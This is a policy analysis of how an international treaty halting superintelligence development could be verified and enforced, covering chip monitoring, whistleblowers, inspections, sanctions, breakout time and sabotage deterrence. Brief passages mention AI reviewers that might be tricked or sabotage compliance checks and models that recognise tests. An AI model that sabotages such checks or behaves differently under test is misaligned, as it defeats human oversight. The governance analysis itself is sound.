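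In the model, monitoring may miss a violation but never reports one that did not happen. This is optimistic for research, where a permitted experiment can look just like a forbidden one. Inspectors would raise false alarms, and a government might be punished for work the treaty allowed.

### What this means for AI and brain research

Vaynman and Volpe expect efforts to control military AI to face "insurmountable challenges". The difference between a military and a civilian system may lie deep in the code, and armed forces and companies are both putting AI into almost everything. They suggest that states regulate what others do with such technologies instead of who has them. A state could then respond only after the harm was done, which might be tolerable for a cyberattack but could be too late for ASI.

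Vaynman and Volpe's pessimism applies less well to a halt. They consider a ban on military AI that leaves civilian AI alone, whereas a halt would stop work on more general AI regardless of who was doing it or why. Inspectors would have to distinguish forbidden projects from permitted ones, rather than military uses from civilian ones, and the difficulty would depend on where the treaty draws the line. Their forecast also extends the theory beyond the 24 technologies they tested. AI is not among them because Vaynman and Volpe left out technologies that only enhance or form part of a weapon.

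The two features can be applied separately to the kinds of work that a treaty might restrict. The ratings below are rough judgements.

| Activity | Could inspectors recognise it? | How widely is it used? | Prospects for a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large training runs | Fairly easily, from their scale | Very widely | Possible if inspectors can protect secrets |
| Small experiments with training methods | With great difficulty | Very widely | Worst |
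| Imaging an entire human brain | Easily, since it needs a factory full of microscopes | Hardly at all | Best |
| Studying how brains learn | Only once somebody applies it to AI | Widely in medicine, little in armed forces | Depends on finding a rule that inspectors can check |

Inspectors could visit a neuroscience laboratory without learning much of military value. But they might watch an experiment on rat memory for a month and still not know whether it would help dementia patients, AI developers or both. Biology and chemistry also have few military uses and many civilian ones, so the treaties on biological and chemical weapons are the closest precedents.

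### The biological and chemical weapons treaties

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans germs and toxins as weapons but permits peaceful work on them, such as making vaccines. It has no inspectors. A state that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union signed the convention and then expanded its weapons programme, much of it inside Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that also did medical work. Tens of thousands of people took part. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. Russia's president admitted to the programme in 1992.

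Inspections might have made it harder to develop biological weapons in secret, but equipment that grows bacteria for vaccines can also grow them for weapons. States spent years negotiating an inspection system, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001. It argued that the inspections would not catch cheats and would put military and commercial secrets at risk. Vaynman and Volpe describe the same two problems and class biotechnology since 1953 among the hardest technologies to control.

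The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 is much stronger. It requires states to declare and destroy their chemical weapons under verification, but lets them use toxic chemicals for purposes it does not prohibit (United Nations, 2025). It lists the most dangerous chemicals, requires states to declare plants that handle more than certain amounts, and provides for inspections. By 2023 the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) had verified the destruction of every declared stockpile, according to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm.

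Armed forces make little use of chemical weapons, so inspecting a chemical plant reveals almost nothing about their other capabilities. But the chemical industry is enormous, and Vaynman and Volpe report that companies pressed for limits on inspections to protect their trade secrets.

Syria shows what a system based on declarations can miss. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and declared a weapons programme, which the OPCW was thought to have eliminated by 2016. After Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, the new authorities began cooperating with inspectors. In March 2026 a UN official told the Security Council that more than a hundred other sites might have been involved, according to Rev's transcript, *UN Security Council Meeting on 3/10/26* (2026). A Syrian official later said the new government had found raw materials and munitions from Assad's secret programme,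 according to L'Orient Today's *Syria regains its voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog*. In August 2026, 42 munitions from the remaining programme were destroyed, which Britain welcomed in the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*.

Insiders helped to expose what the inspectors had not found, but only after Assad's government had fallen. The OPCW (2026) reports that chemical weapons experts from that government gave it information in August 2025 that led to one site with undeclared items.

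The convention also lets any member demand a challenge inspection, which sends inspectors anywhere in another member's territory at short notice, including to undeclared sites. The other member has no right to refuse. No state has requested one since the convention took effect in 1997, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat’s Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). States have instead asked for less formal missions in Syria and several other countries. The convention does not allow the OPCW's staff to start an investigation themselves (OPCW 2025).

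States probably avoid challenge inspections because an accusation is a hostile act. If the inspectors found nothing, the accuser would look foolish, and the accused might demand an inspection in return. Many members have also not fully prepared to receive inspectors. By May 2025, 51 of the 193 members had not named a point of entry for inspectors, and 107 had provided no information about radio frequencies.

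An AI treaty would be safer if its inspections did not depend on one government openly accusing another. It could allow short-notice visits to sites chosen at random or by its own inspectors. These visits would need to happen regularly, because a state that had already received several routine ones would find it harder to treat the next as an insult.

The use of chemical weapons is also easier to verify than AI research because it leaves victims and residues, while a forbidden experiment on a training method may leave only a file. Britain could accuse Russia of repeated violations in the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties* because people had been poisoned.

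### How little computing a new idea needs

Inspectors of AI research would mostly have to look for people, code and computers, whereas chemical inspectors can look for particular substances. The research may also need only a few computers. Peter Barnett of MIRI examined 36 innovations used in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese DeepSeek-V3. He traced each one to the paper that introduced it and estimated how much computation the experiments took and how fast the hardware was.

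According to *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, researchers developed about half of the innovations it examined with less computing capacity than eight H100s. The MIRI draft would let people keep up to 16 H100s without declaring them. The transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on a single machine with eight older chips. One H100 running at 40% of its peak could repeat that computation in a little over a day.

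Nine of the 36 innovations took a negligible amount of total computation. Many of these are faster ways of doing the same arithmetic, so researchers could check that they were correct without training a model. Some still needed a lot of hardware for a short time. ZeRO, a way of dividing a model among many chips, for example, needed machines about as fast as 50 H100s. A limit on undeclared hardware could therefore obstruct some research that a limit on total computation would not.

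These estimates come from published papers, which usually leave out failed experiments, so the researchers probably used more computing than Barnett could count. They might, however, have been able to produce the same innovations with less than they used. Barnett also excluded innovations that companies kept secret and those in later stages of training, such as methods that teach models to reason through problems.

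The figure of one half is also an average over several years, and experiments are growing. Among innovations that used significant computation, total computation rose about 2.5-fold a year and hardware speed about twofold. A small hidden cluster would probably have been enough for a smaller share of the most recent ideas.

An idea that works in a small experiment may fail in a large one. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) reports that practitioners often find this, and cites work by Gundlach and colleagues showing that the benefit of several important innovations depends on the scale of training. A secret team with eight H100s might find ten promising methods without knowing which would work at larger scale. To find out, it would need a larger cluster, which would be easier to detect.

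Nobody outside the leading companies knows how much a shortage of computing holds research back, and economists who have studied the question disagree. Restrictions might also change what researchers look for. Barnett points out that scientists short of computing could turn to ideas that need little of it to develop and help most with small models. Those ideas would be the most useful to somebody with a hidden cluster.

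### How many people a treaty would have to watch

If hidden chips are hard to rule out, inspectors could focus on the people who know how to use them. Estimates of their number range from a few thousand, counting only the technical staff of leading AI companies, to tens of millions, counting every software engineer. Scher considers tens of thousands reasonable, though the number would be much higher if a ban covered improvements in prompting.

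Most of these people would probably stop if the law told them to. They could lose their careers or go to prison, their colleagues might disapprove, and investors would invest elsewhere. Scher guesses that a ban would cut the total effort on frontier AI research to between 1% and 10% of its former level. He calls this speculative and says it depends on whether people believe that governments will enforce the ban. No experiment or historical comparison supports the estimate.

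Even if he is right, progress might fall by less than effort, because researchers often duplicate each other's work. If progress fell in proportion to effort, a cut to 10% would reduce today's threefold yearly improvement in algorithms to about 12%, and a hundredfold improvement would take about 42 years. If progress fell only with the square root of effort, the same cut would leave algorithms improving by about 41% a year, and a hundredfold improvement would take 13 years. Even on this second assumption, it would take 42 years if effort were cut to 1%.

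The people who continued the research would also be unusual. Some would be ideologues working alone, who might achieve little. Others might work, with good security and plenty of money, for a government that was breaking the treaty it had signed.

### Twenty-eight ways to check

Scher lists 28 mechanisms, in four groups, for checking compliance or making violations less likely. The list is a starting point for research, since he expects some of the mechanisms to prove undesirable, and others are not ready to use.

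| What the group is for | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Finding secret projects (8) | Whistleblowers; intelligence on known suspects; intelligence to find unknown ones; interviews; international search warrants; orders from leaders to comply; lie detection; sting operations |
| Watching declared organisations (12) | Automated code review; resident auditors; monitoring software on work devices; checks on chip design tools; checks on chip factories; signed statements from staff; registration of research plans; review before publication; training for researchers; record-keeping; tests for unexplained gains in ability; secure workplaces |
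| Checking declared chips (5) | Review of training code for unfamiliar methods; monitoring what models are asked and answer; review of training data; detection of forbidden experiments; limiting chips to approved models |
| Keeping dangerous tools from spreading (3) | Preventing models that can do AI research; securing those that exist; securing algorithms and data |

In Scher's view, **whistleblowing** is one of the most useful ways to find secret projects, and it needs no new technology. Governments could set up anonymous channels, pay rewards and offer asylum to informants and their families. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A government with a secret AI project would not pay a fine, so the treaty's members would have to fund the rewards themselves.

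The chance that an insider will report a secret project depends heavily on how many people know about it. If each insider independently has a 0.1% chance of reporting it in a given year, a project with 1,000 insiders has a 63% chance of being reported that year, while one with 50 has a 5% chance. In a repressive state, the chance per person may be far lower. The Soviet biological weapons programme had tens of thousands of workers and still kept its scale hidden for well over a decade.

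**Interviews** could reach researchers who would never come forward. Inspectors would ask people with the relevant skills what they had worked on since the ban began. Chemical weapons inspectors are already allowed to question staff at the plants they visit. Scher suggests that an official from the researcher's own country might oversee the interview to prevent misconduct. The official would protect the researcher from foreign inspectors, but could also frighten the researcher into silence.

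Lie detectors would add little on their own. American intelligence agencies use polygraphs to screen their staff, but scientists have not established that they are reliable for this. Suppose 100 of 20,000 researchers were cheating, and a test caught 80% of the cheats while wrongly flagging 10% of the innocent. It would flag 80 cheats and 1,990 innocent people. Scher would use a weak signal like this only as a reason to investigate further, but that could still mean investigating nearly 2,000 innocent people.

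**Resident auditors** would work full-time inside the organisations most able to break the rules. The United States has kept resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant since 1978. With one auditor for every 50 researchers, a treaty could cover 20,000 people with 400 auditors, or 800 if America and China each insisted on sending their own. Unlike METR, whose report Anthropic redacted, these auditors would need the power to report a violation without the company's permission. Companies would worry about the auditors also seeing information unrelated to violations.

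**Automated code review** might let a company show that it was complying without revealing its methods to rivals. An AI system would read the organisation's code, experiment logs and research documents, and would report to inspectors only whether it had found something forbidden. The inspectors would still have to prove that the system had read everything, and they would need a reviewer that nobody could trick and that would not itself sabotage the checks. AI tools that look for bugs and security flaws are already common and could be a starting point, but no existing tool meets these standards.

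**Checks for unfamiliar methods** would enforce rules like the MIRI draft's list of approved techniques. Inspectors or an AI reviewer would search the code of declared training runs for any new method that mattered to frontier AI. A secret team could still invent a better method, but the checks would prevent the team from using it on the world's largest clusters, where it would be most useful. The team could still use it on hidden chips, and if the method were ten times as efficient as older ones, 100 hidden H100s could do the work of 1,000. Better training data could also improve a model without any unfamiliar code, so Scher proposes reviewing data separately, although the techniques for this need more research.

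Research on better chips looks much easier to police than research on algorithms. Three companies sell most of the software that engineers need to design advanced chips, and only a handful of factories can make the chips. A team would have to show a secret chip design to one of these factories to have it made, but would need only a computer to use a secret algorithm.

The weaker mechanisms could still make cheating harder. Every few months, five or more employees from different departments might have to sign a statement that their organisation was doing no forbidden research, much as American executives personally certify their company's accounts. Inspectors could also test new models for abilities that the permitted methods and computation do not explain. But researchers cannot predict abilities accurately, and some models can distinguish tests from ordinary use, so an odd result would justify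 only a closer inspection.

### When AI does the research

These methods mostly assume that people do the research. Scher expects AI to be doing a substantial share of it, and perhaps all, by the time a treaty takes effect. The AI companies published figures in 2026 that suggest this may happen soon, though the figures are self-reported.

Anthropic said in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code it added to its products and systems in May. That figure measures the volume of code, and people may still have decided what to build and checked the result. In September, Anthropic said Claude was leading 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to decide which work counted as led by Claude.

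OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can complete well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities. But Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed a person to intervene. OpenAI hopes to have a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028.

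An outside study, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), found less impressive results. Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Two cases are too few to establish how good the agents are in general, and newer models have appeared since. Still, the results suggest that choosing a worthwhile experiment and interpreting it correctly were harder for AI than running it.

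If AI overcomes this, a secret project will need far fewer people. With the same 0.1% chance per insider, a project with ten insiders has only a 1% chance of exposure each year, so whistleblowers and interviews would lose most of their value. Scher observes that a secret project today needs both experts and computing, but will need only computing once AI is good enough.

Copies of a model are also much harder to find than people. Scientists have careers, colleagues and salaries, and an intelligence agency might notice if 200 of the best ones stopped publishing, whereas anyone who has a model's file can copy it. Running a model takes far fewer chips than training it, and smaller models can run on a home computer. Inspectors could scan the requests people send to models on declared chips, but Scher thinks this would give high confidence only if it covered nearly every cluster that could run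 a capable model.

Governments could instead try to stop such models from existing or spreading. Scher's examples include limiting code to 5% of a model's training data and requiring the finished model to score below a set level on tests of AI research ability. These limits would also make models worse at programming, one of the main things customers buy them for. No one can yet prove that a model lacks an ability, because someone may find a better way to bring it out.

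It may soon be too late for this approach in any case. If openly downloadable models stay about four months behind the best private ones, they could roughly match the private models of August 2026 around the end of 2026.

AI systems that do research would be easier to monitor than human researchers. Recording everything a person types is a serious intrusion, but far fewer people would object to recording everything a model does. A company that had replaced most of its scientists with AI could let inspectors examine complete logs of the work, and AI could read those logs faster than any team of human auditors. However, a model that can reliably recognise a new advance in AI probably understands the subject well enough to help make one, so the treaty's inspectors would need to keep their tools secure.

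### The cost to science

Scientists usually publish their findings so that others can check and build on them. Under these proposals, some scientists would have to register their plans, hand over their code and wait for permission to publish. They could face prison for pursuing an idea that was legal the year before. Barnett accepts that restrictions would delay the benefits of AI as well as the risks, but thinks some delay is probably worth it.

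Governments and universities have restricted research before, though not in a field as large and open as AI. American law treats nuclear weapon designs as secret from the moment somebody thinks of them. Since 1951 the government has also been able to stop inventors from publishing patent applications that would endanger national security. Universities review experiments on people in advance, and most scientists accept this. But few private individuals ever wanted to design a nuclear bomb, whereas millions of people write software, and many put their code online for anyone to use.

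The ban would also harm some research it doesn't cover. A neuroscientist who studies learning, or a statistician who finds a faster way to fit a model, might avoid a promising question because an official could later decide it helped AI. Nobody would record the experiments they didn't do. Scher warns that even well-meaning governments could harm legitimate research by applying the rules badly, and that others might use the same powers for political repression.

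His main safeguard is to have software do most of the checking and report only possible violations, which a person would then review. An international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, could approve searches, so that neither a foreign government nor a protective local one had the final say. Registration could also be quick if software handled the simple cases, whereas some medical researchers wait months for approval.

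These safeguards mainly protect privacy and secrets, and do less for a scientist whose work the software has wrongly classed as forbidden. She would need to be told the reason, have a deadline for the decision, and be able to appeal to people who understand her field. But to judge the appeal, those people would have to read the idea the treaty was meant to keep from spreading.

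## Enforcing the treaty

If a defector reports an undeclared data centre, or inspectors find a forbidden method in a company's training code, the treaty's members must find out what happened and stop it, perhaps within weeks. The MIRI draft allows them to use inspections, sanctions and, as a last resort, force. These measures might well work against a weak state, but the countries most able to build ASI are also the hardest to coerce.

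### From complaint to inspection

Under the draft, a member that suspects another of breaking the treaty sends it a formal notice. The suspected state has 36 hours to acknowledge the notice and five days to explain itself. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days, but Scher and colleagues want a quicker answer because AI changes quickly. A complainant that is still unsatisfied can turn to the Executive Council, which would begin with two members, the United States and China. A member with credible evidence can also ask the council for a challenge inspection. Once the council agrees, the host country has 24 hours to open the site, and officials from another member may search anyone who leaves in the meantime.

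A state that waited until each deadline could delay inspectors for about a week. Ten thousand hidden H100s could exceed the draft's limit on new models in three days, so the training run might finish before inspectors arrived. The visit would still be worthwhile, because one such run probably wouldn't produce an ASI and inspectors could confiscate the chips.

The voting rule is a bigger problem. The council acts only by unanimous consent, according to MIRI's summary, so either the United States or China could block an inspection on its own territory. The inspected country must also approve the inspectors, and no country has to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of that treaty's council vote to stop it. An AI treaty could copy this rule once its council had more members, but the United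 States and China might then refuse to sign.

The draft partly makes up for the veto by letting both countries keep spying. Each would use its own intelligence agencies to verify compliance, and the treaty's technical staff would have to share everything they collected with both countries. If China blocked an inspection, the United States would probably become more suspicious, but it would have to decide alone how to respond.

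### Sanctions and force

When the council agrees that a state has broken the rules, it can impose more monitoring, require the state to give up AI hardware or call for sanctions. Article XII also permits "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks on AI projects, the seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware. Before taking such action, except in an emergency, a state must try measures such as trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. It must also publicly identify its targets and say what would make it stop. It may not use the operation to annex territory or overthrow a government. The other members promise not to retaliate.

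A single member can take these actions if it has credible evidence that somebody is trying to build ASI, and the council reviews them afterwards. The draft therefore requires unanimity for an inspection but not for an air strike. This avoids the veto, but it is dangerous because a state that cannot get an inspection might decide that force is its only option. Scher and colleagues spell out the threat because they think a clear threat deters better, and because the text can then limit how states use force.

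The promise not to retaliate would bind only states that had signed. The UN Charter forbids force except with the Security Council's approval or in self-defence "if an armed attack occurs" (Article 51). The draft asserts that self-defence may require pre-emptive action against ASI. Many lawyers accept self-defence against an attack that is about to happen, but training a model is not an attack, and the harm might be years away. The Security Council's approval would settle the legal question, but any of its five permanent members, including the United States and China, can veto it.

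### States outside the treaty

Coercion is most likely to work against a small country that refuses to join. In a post about such countries, MIRI proposes that members refuse to sell them AI chips or chipmaking machines, ban imports of their AI services, and forbid members' own companies and citizens to help with restricted research there. If China, the United States and America's close allies all belonged to the treaty, an outsider would find it almost impossible to make state-of-the-art chips, and the chips it already had would gradually wear out. Members would also have to stop it from renting members' chips over the internet.

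Denying supplies might work better for AI than it did against North Korea, which could make plutonium in its own reactor. The main risks are smuggled chips, better algorithms and emigrating researchers. MIRI warns that even a few experts who moved to a state outside the treaty could help it disproportionately. It wants researchers to know that they could be arrested wherever they did the work. It would also pay former AI developers to do safer research. Governments did something similar in 1994, when they set up the International Science and Technology Center to keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful jobs.

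MIRI also wants to make membership attractive. Members could use the coalition's computers for permitted AI, and rich members would help poor ones pay for monitoring. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 offered a similar bargain, in which countries that gave up nuclear weapons could get help with nuclear power.

Access to computers is a safer reward than nuclear technology. A country that learns to enrich uranium for power stations can use the same knowledge to make a bomb. The coalition could monitor the computers it rented out and immediately cut off any country that cheated. A small country might dislike this arrangement because its hospitals and companies would depend on machines that Washington or Beijing could turn off. It might prefer chips on its own territory, but then inspectors would have more sites to check.

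*Wouldn't some nations reject a ban*, a page from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that any government that understood ASI would want to join a ban, because nobody wants to die. It points out that even North Korea has never used its nuclear weapons, but North Korea did build them, and with ASI the danger lies in building it. The page accepts that a leader might gamble if he saw a 95% chance of great wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. It says the major powers should respond to this risk by making it unmistakably clear that they would use force.

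### A secret project inside a member state

If a company is hiding a project from its government, the government can send in the police, but if the government itself is responsible, the other treaty members need evidence that will persuade one another. The best evidence might come from a spy or an intercepted message, which an intelligence agency would be reluctant to reveal. But many governments would want to see that evidence, because they remember the false American and British claims about Iraqi weapons before the 2003 war.

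The punishment for cheating has to be severe enough to deter other states, but not so severe that the cheating state leaves the treaty. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence* (Scher, 2025) lists closer inspection as one possible response to weak evidence of cheating, and cites the extra monitoring of Iran under its 2015 nuclear deal. A treaty could also let a state admit a small violation, surrender the chips involved and remain a member. Otherwise, a government that had hidden a few hundred chips might decide it had nothing to lose by continuing to cheat.

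Members might also overreact to suspected violations. MIRI expects that states with their own chips might abandon the treaty and join the race if they were not certain they could stop a secret project. An unproven rumour could therefore do almost as much damage as a real violation. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaders may have to weigh the risk that a secret project succeeds against the risk of ending the agreement and building ASI themselves.

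### If the United States or China left

The draft lets any member withdraw if extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. A departing member must give a year's notice, surrender its large chip clusters, and hand over or disable its advanced chipmaking equipment. It can still face Protective Actions after it leaves. Scher and colleagues say this goes beyond any withdrawal clause they could readily find in earlier treaties.

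A small country might comply, but a superpower leaving the treaty to build ASI would want to keep its chips. The United States has left arms treaties before. In 2019 it withdrew from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which was meant to last indefinitely, because it said Russia had broken it.

Denying chips to a country that already had millions would have little immediate effect. Later, it would probably hurt China more than the United States. China still cannot make the best chips by itself. The United States relies on companies in the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea, but those governments would have to agree to deny chips to the country that protects them. Sanctions between the two largest economies would be very expensive for both, and would probably take years to have much effect.

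The remaining option is to use force against a country with nuclear weapons. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) argues that a state might accept the risk of nuclear war to stop a rival from gaining an AI that threatened its survival. Suppose China thought an American ASI project had a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. Suppose also that a strike would halve this chance but carry a 10% risk of nuclear war. The strike would make sense only if the catastrophe were at least 1.3 times as bad as the war. Leaders who expected human extinction would probably think it was, so they might carry out a threat to strike. But a strike that only delayed the project by six months would be much harder to justify, and American leaders might not believe that China would strike.

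The most credible threat against a country that breaks the treaty is to start racing again. This is legal once the treaty has collapsed, and it keeps the defector from winning easily. In a trust dilemma, the threat should be enough to keep both countries in the treaty as long as each still fears ASI. It fails if one country loses that fear, for instance because its scientists believe they have made ASI safe, and both countries then return to racing.

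### How much warning a breakout would give

In nuclear diplomacy, breakout time is how long a country would need to make enough nuclear material for one bomb. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran aimed to lengthen the country's breakout time from two or three months to at least a year. For AI, breakout time is the time between a state's decision to abandon the treaty's limits and its first artificial superintelligence. Enforcement works only if other states can detect the breakout, agree on a response and disable the project within that time.

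The MIRI draft keeps existing chips running in monitored sites, which preserves today's services but also leaves a country that breaks the treaty with the chips for a large training run. A country with a million H100s, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second, could complete a 10²⁷ FLOP run in 29 days if it could link them all. A 10²⁹ FLOP run would take about eight years. Nobody knows how much computation an ASI needs, but if 10²⁷ FLOP is enough, diplomacy and sanctions would be far too slow.

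Scher and colleagues mention several ways to get more warning, but their draft includes none of them. The United States and China could install kill switches in each other's clusters. They could make chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their licences, or put important AI hardware in third countries, which could confiscate it. The most drastic option is to dismantle the chips and the factories that make them. In the next table, the estimate for dismantling comes from Scher and colleagues, and the others are rough judgements.

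| Arrangement | What a defector would have to do | Likely warning | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips in monitored sites at home | Expel the inspectors and reconnect the chips | Weeks, or longer if ASI needs much more computing | Everything needed for a breakout stays in place |
| Kill switches or shared licences | Defeat the controls or make new chips | Depends on how secure the controls are | A rival or a hacker could shut down useful services |
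| Chips in third countries | Seize or replace them | Perhaps a year or more | The host countries gain power over everyone else |
| Chips and factories dismantled | Rebuild the industry | A decade or more | The world loses most of today's AI |

Shared licences look like the best compromise if engineers can make them secure. Other countries could stop a defector's chips by not renewing their licences, which is much less dangerous than bombing the chips. But each superpower would have to give the other a veto over computers that its own economy relies on. Each would also worry about losing those computers in an unrelated crisis, such as a war over Taiwan.

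Scher and colleagues are optimistic that good verification and enough political will would stop "rogue states" from building ASI even if the chips remain. That is plausible for most countries, but a superpower that left the treaty would be much harder to stop.

### Threatening sabotage

The threat of sabotage could restrain both superpowers without a treaty, according to *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang. They argue that no superpower would let a rival turn a lead in AI into permanent dominance. It would secretly sabotage the rival's training runs or, if that failed, destroy its data centres. Expecting this, neither side would make a serious attempt at ASI. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction that is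 supposed to prevent nuclear war.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains why the nuclear comparison is imperfect. In its model of a nuclear standoff, a state gains by striking first only if the prize for winning is worth more than

V* = [I + (1 − π)D]/π

where π is the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, D is the damage from retaliation and I is the cost of attacking. If I is 1 and D is 100, the prize must be worth 102 when π is 50% and 910 when π is 10%. Missiles hidden in submarines keep π low, so both sides can afford to wait. In a race to AGI the loser may never be able to retaliate, which was also Hunter Ash's point, so a state has to attack before its rival finishes, without knowing how close the rival is.

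Critics doubt that anyone would know when to attack. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* objects that the red lines are unclear and impossible to monitor. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends that states tell each other in advance which steps would bring which response. That would help, but AI research is becoming automated gradually, so it isn't obvious when a rival should act. It could act when AI leads a quarter of a company's research, when AI leads most of it, or only when people have stopped supervising.

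A state would also have to see what its rival was doing. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that this is harder than the proposal assumes. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want data centres to be more transparent, but a better algorithm could emerge from a few small experiments that satellites would not detect. Enough transparency to solve the problem would require inspectors, so the two countries would need something very like a treaty.

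Sabotage might also fail, or start a war. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025), doubt that states could reliably tell who had carried out an attack or be sure of retaliating. A developer could keep copies of a model in several places and restart an interrupted run. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if companies protected themselves well against cyberattacks and other sabotage, states could threaten only missile strikes, and the situation would be dangerously unstable. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests building data centres far from cities, which would save lives in an attack but might also make an attack more tempting.

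*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) restates the general reply that capable states would probably threaten sabotage whatever anybody recommends, so it is better to make the threats predictable. This is reasonable if the prediction is correct. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that it is, and they complain that the original paper doesn't make clear whether it is predicting sabotage or recommending it.

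Deterrence is more promising as a support for a treaty than as a replacement. A treaty would supply agreed limits, inspectors and a way for states to prove their compliance, while the threat of sabotage would discourage them from breaking it. Still, *Against racing to AGI* predicts that deterrence would slow AI progress but not stop it permanently, so deterrence alone could not sustain a halt of several decades.

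### The nuclear record

In 1963 President Kennedy worried that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons within about a decade. Nine have them today. South Africa dismantled its six bombs and joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up the Soviet warheads on their territory, and South Korea and Taiwan stopped secret nuclear weapons work under American pressure. Nearly every other country has stayed within the treaty's limits.

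The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is only part of the reason so few countries have nuclear weapons. Many countries never wanted them, and others relied on an ally's. South Korea and Taiwan gave up their weapons programs partly because they depended on the United States for protection, and nobody can put that kind of pressure on the United States or China.

North Korea is the clearest failure. It joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985. In 1993 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, suspected that it had undeclared plutonium and demanded a special inspection. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the treaty. It suspended its departure one day before the three-month notice period ended, then left in 2003, claiming that it needed to wait only one more day. It tested a bomb in 2006. The Security Council imposed sanctions and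 made them much tighter over the following years, but North Korea kept its weapons. China, its main trading partner, was unwilling to let the North Korean economy collapse. An AI treaty that China helped to lead might have more success against a state like this, if China cared more about ASI than about its neighbour's stability.

Iran has stayed in the NPT, but its secret enrichment plant at Natanz became public in 2002, and the Security Council began imposing sanctions in 2006. A computer worm known as Stuxnet, reportedly an American and Israeli operation, destroyed many of Iran's centrifuges in 2010, but Iran replaced them. A 2015 deal limited Iran's enrichment in return for relief from sanctions, but the United States withdrew in 2018 and Iran began exceeding the limits a year later. MIRI says Iran is attempting to develop nuclear weapons. Iran denies this, and American intelligence agencies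 judged in March 2025 that it was not building a nuclear weapon.

Force can destroy equipment, but it may also end the inspections that are the attackers' best source of information about what is left. Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and the United States joined in nine days later. Iran then suspended cooperation with the IAEA. European governments brought back the UN sanctions in September, but Russia and China refused to recognise them. At the end of 2025, inspectors still could not account for about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium that Iran had possessed before the attacks. American and British bombing of Iraq in 1998 had a similar effect. UN inspectors left just beforehand and stayed away for four years.

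MIRI wants at least as many states to adhere to an AI treaty as to the NPT. But a ban on ASI might not survive even one breakout, so an AI treaty would have to do better than the NPT has. That might be possible because advanced chips are harder to make than a simple nuclear bomb.

### Do enforcement provisions work?

Steven Hoffman and colleagues studied a much wider range of agreements in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (PNAS, 2022). They reviewed 224 studies of what treaties had achieved and pooled the results of the 82 higher-quality ones in a meta-analysis. Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects, but treaties in other fields, including security, human rights and the environment, mostly did not.

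Enforcement mechanisms were the only feature negotiators could control that seemed able to make those other treaties more effective. This supports the MIRI draft's decision to specify penalties, though not conclusively. Governments may agree to strong enforcement mainly when they already intend to comply, which would make enforcement look more effective than it is. The finding is also weak evidence about air strikes, since treaties very rarely provide for them. And a treaty can work well on average while several members cheat, which would not be good enough for a halt.

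Trade treaties have been successful, perhaps because a country that breaks one can quickly lose access to markets it values, and its partners can retaliate without going to war. An AI treaty could give its members something similar to lose, such as access to shared computers and chip supplies. Hoffman and colleagues also found that effective treaties worked through shared norms and social pressure rather than slow legal processes, so persuading governments and scientists that ASI is dangerous may matter as much as penalties.

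### Surveillance and concentrated power

The powers needed to enforce a halt would also be useful to a dictator. Governments would know where all the large computers were, read the code that ran on them and track where researchers worked. The MIRI draft suggests in a footnote that states might treat deliberate attempts to build ASI as a crime against humanity. The two countries with vetoes would hold most of the power, and one of them is a one-party state that already watches its citizens closely.

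Scher and colleagues accept that states could abuse the agreement, but argue that ASI without a treaty would be worse. A private company would probably build it with little public oversight, and between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. If they could make it obey them, nobody else might ever be able to remove them from power. A halt would give people time to create institutions that could prevent this. Scher and colleagues also note that governments already inspect nuclear plants, restrict some research and conduct extensive surveillance. They propose narrow legal powers, openness and control by several countries as safeguards against abuse.

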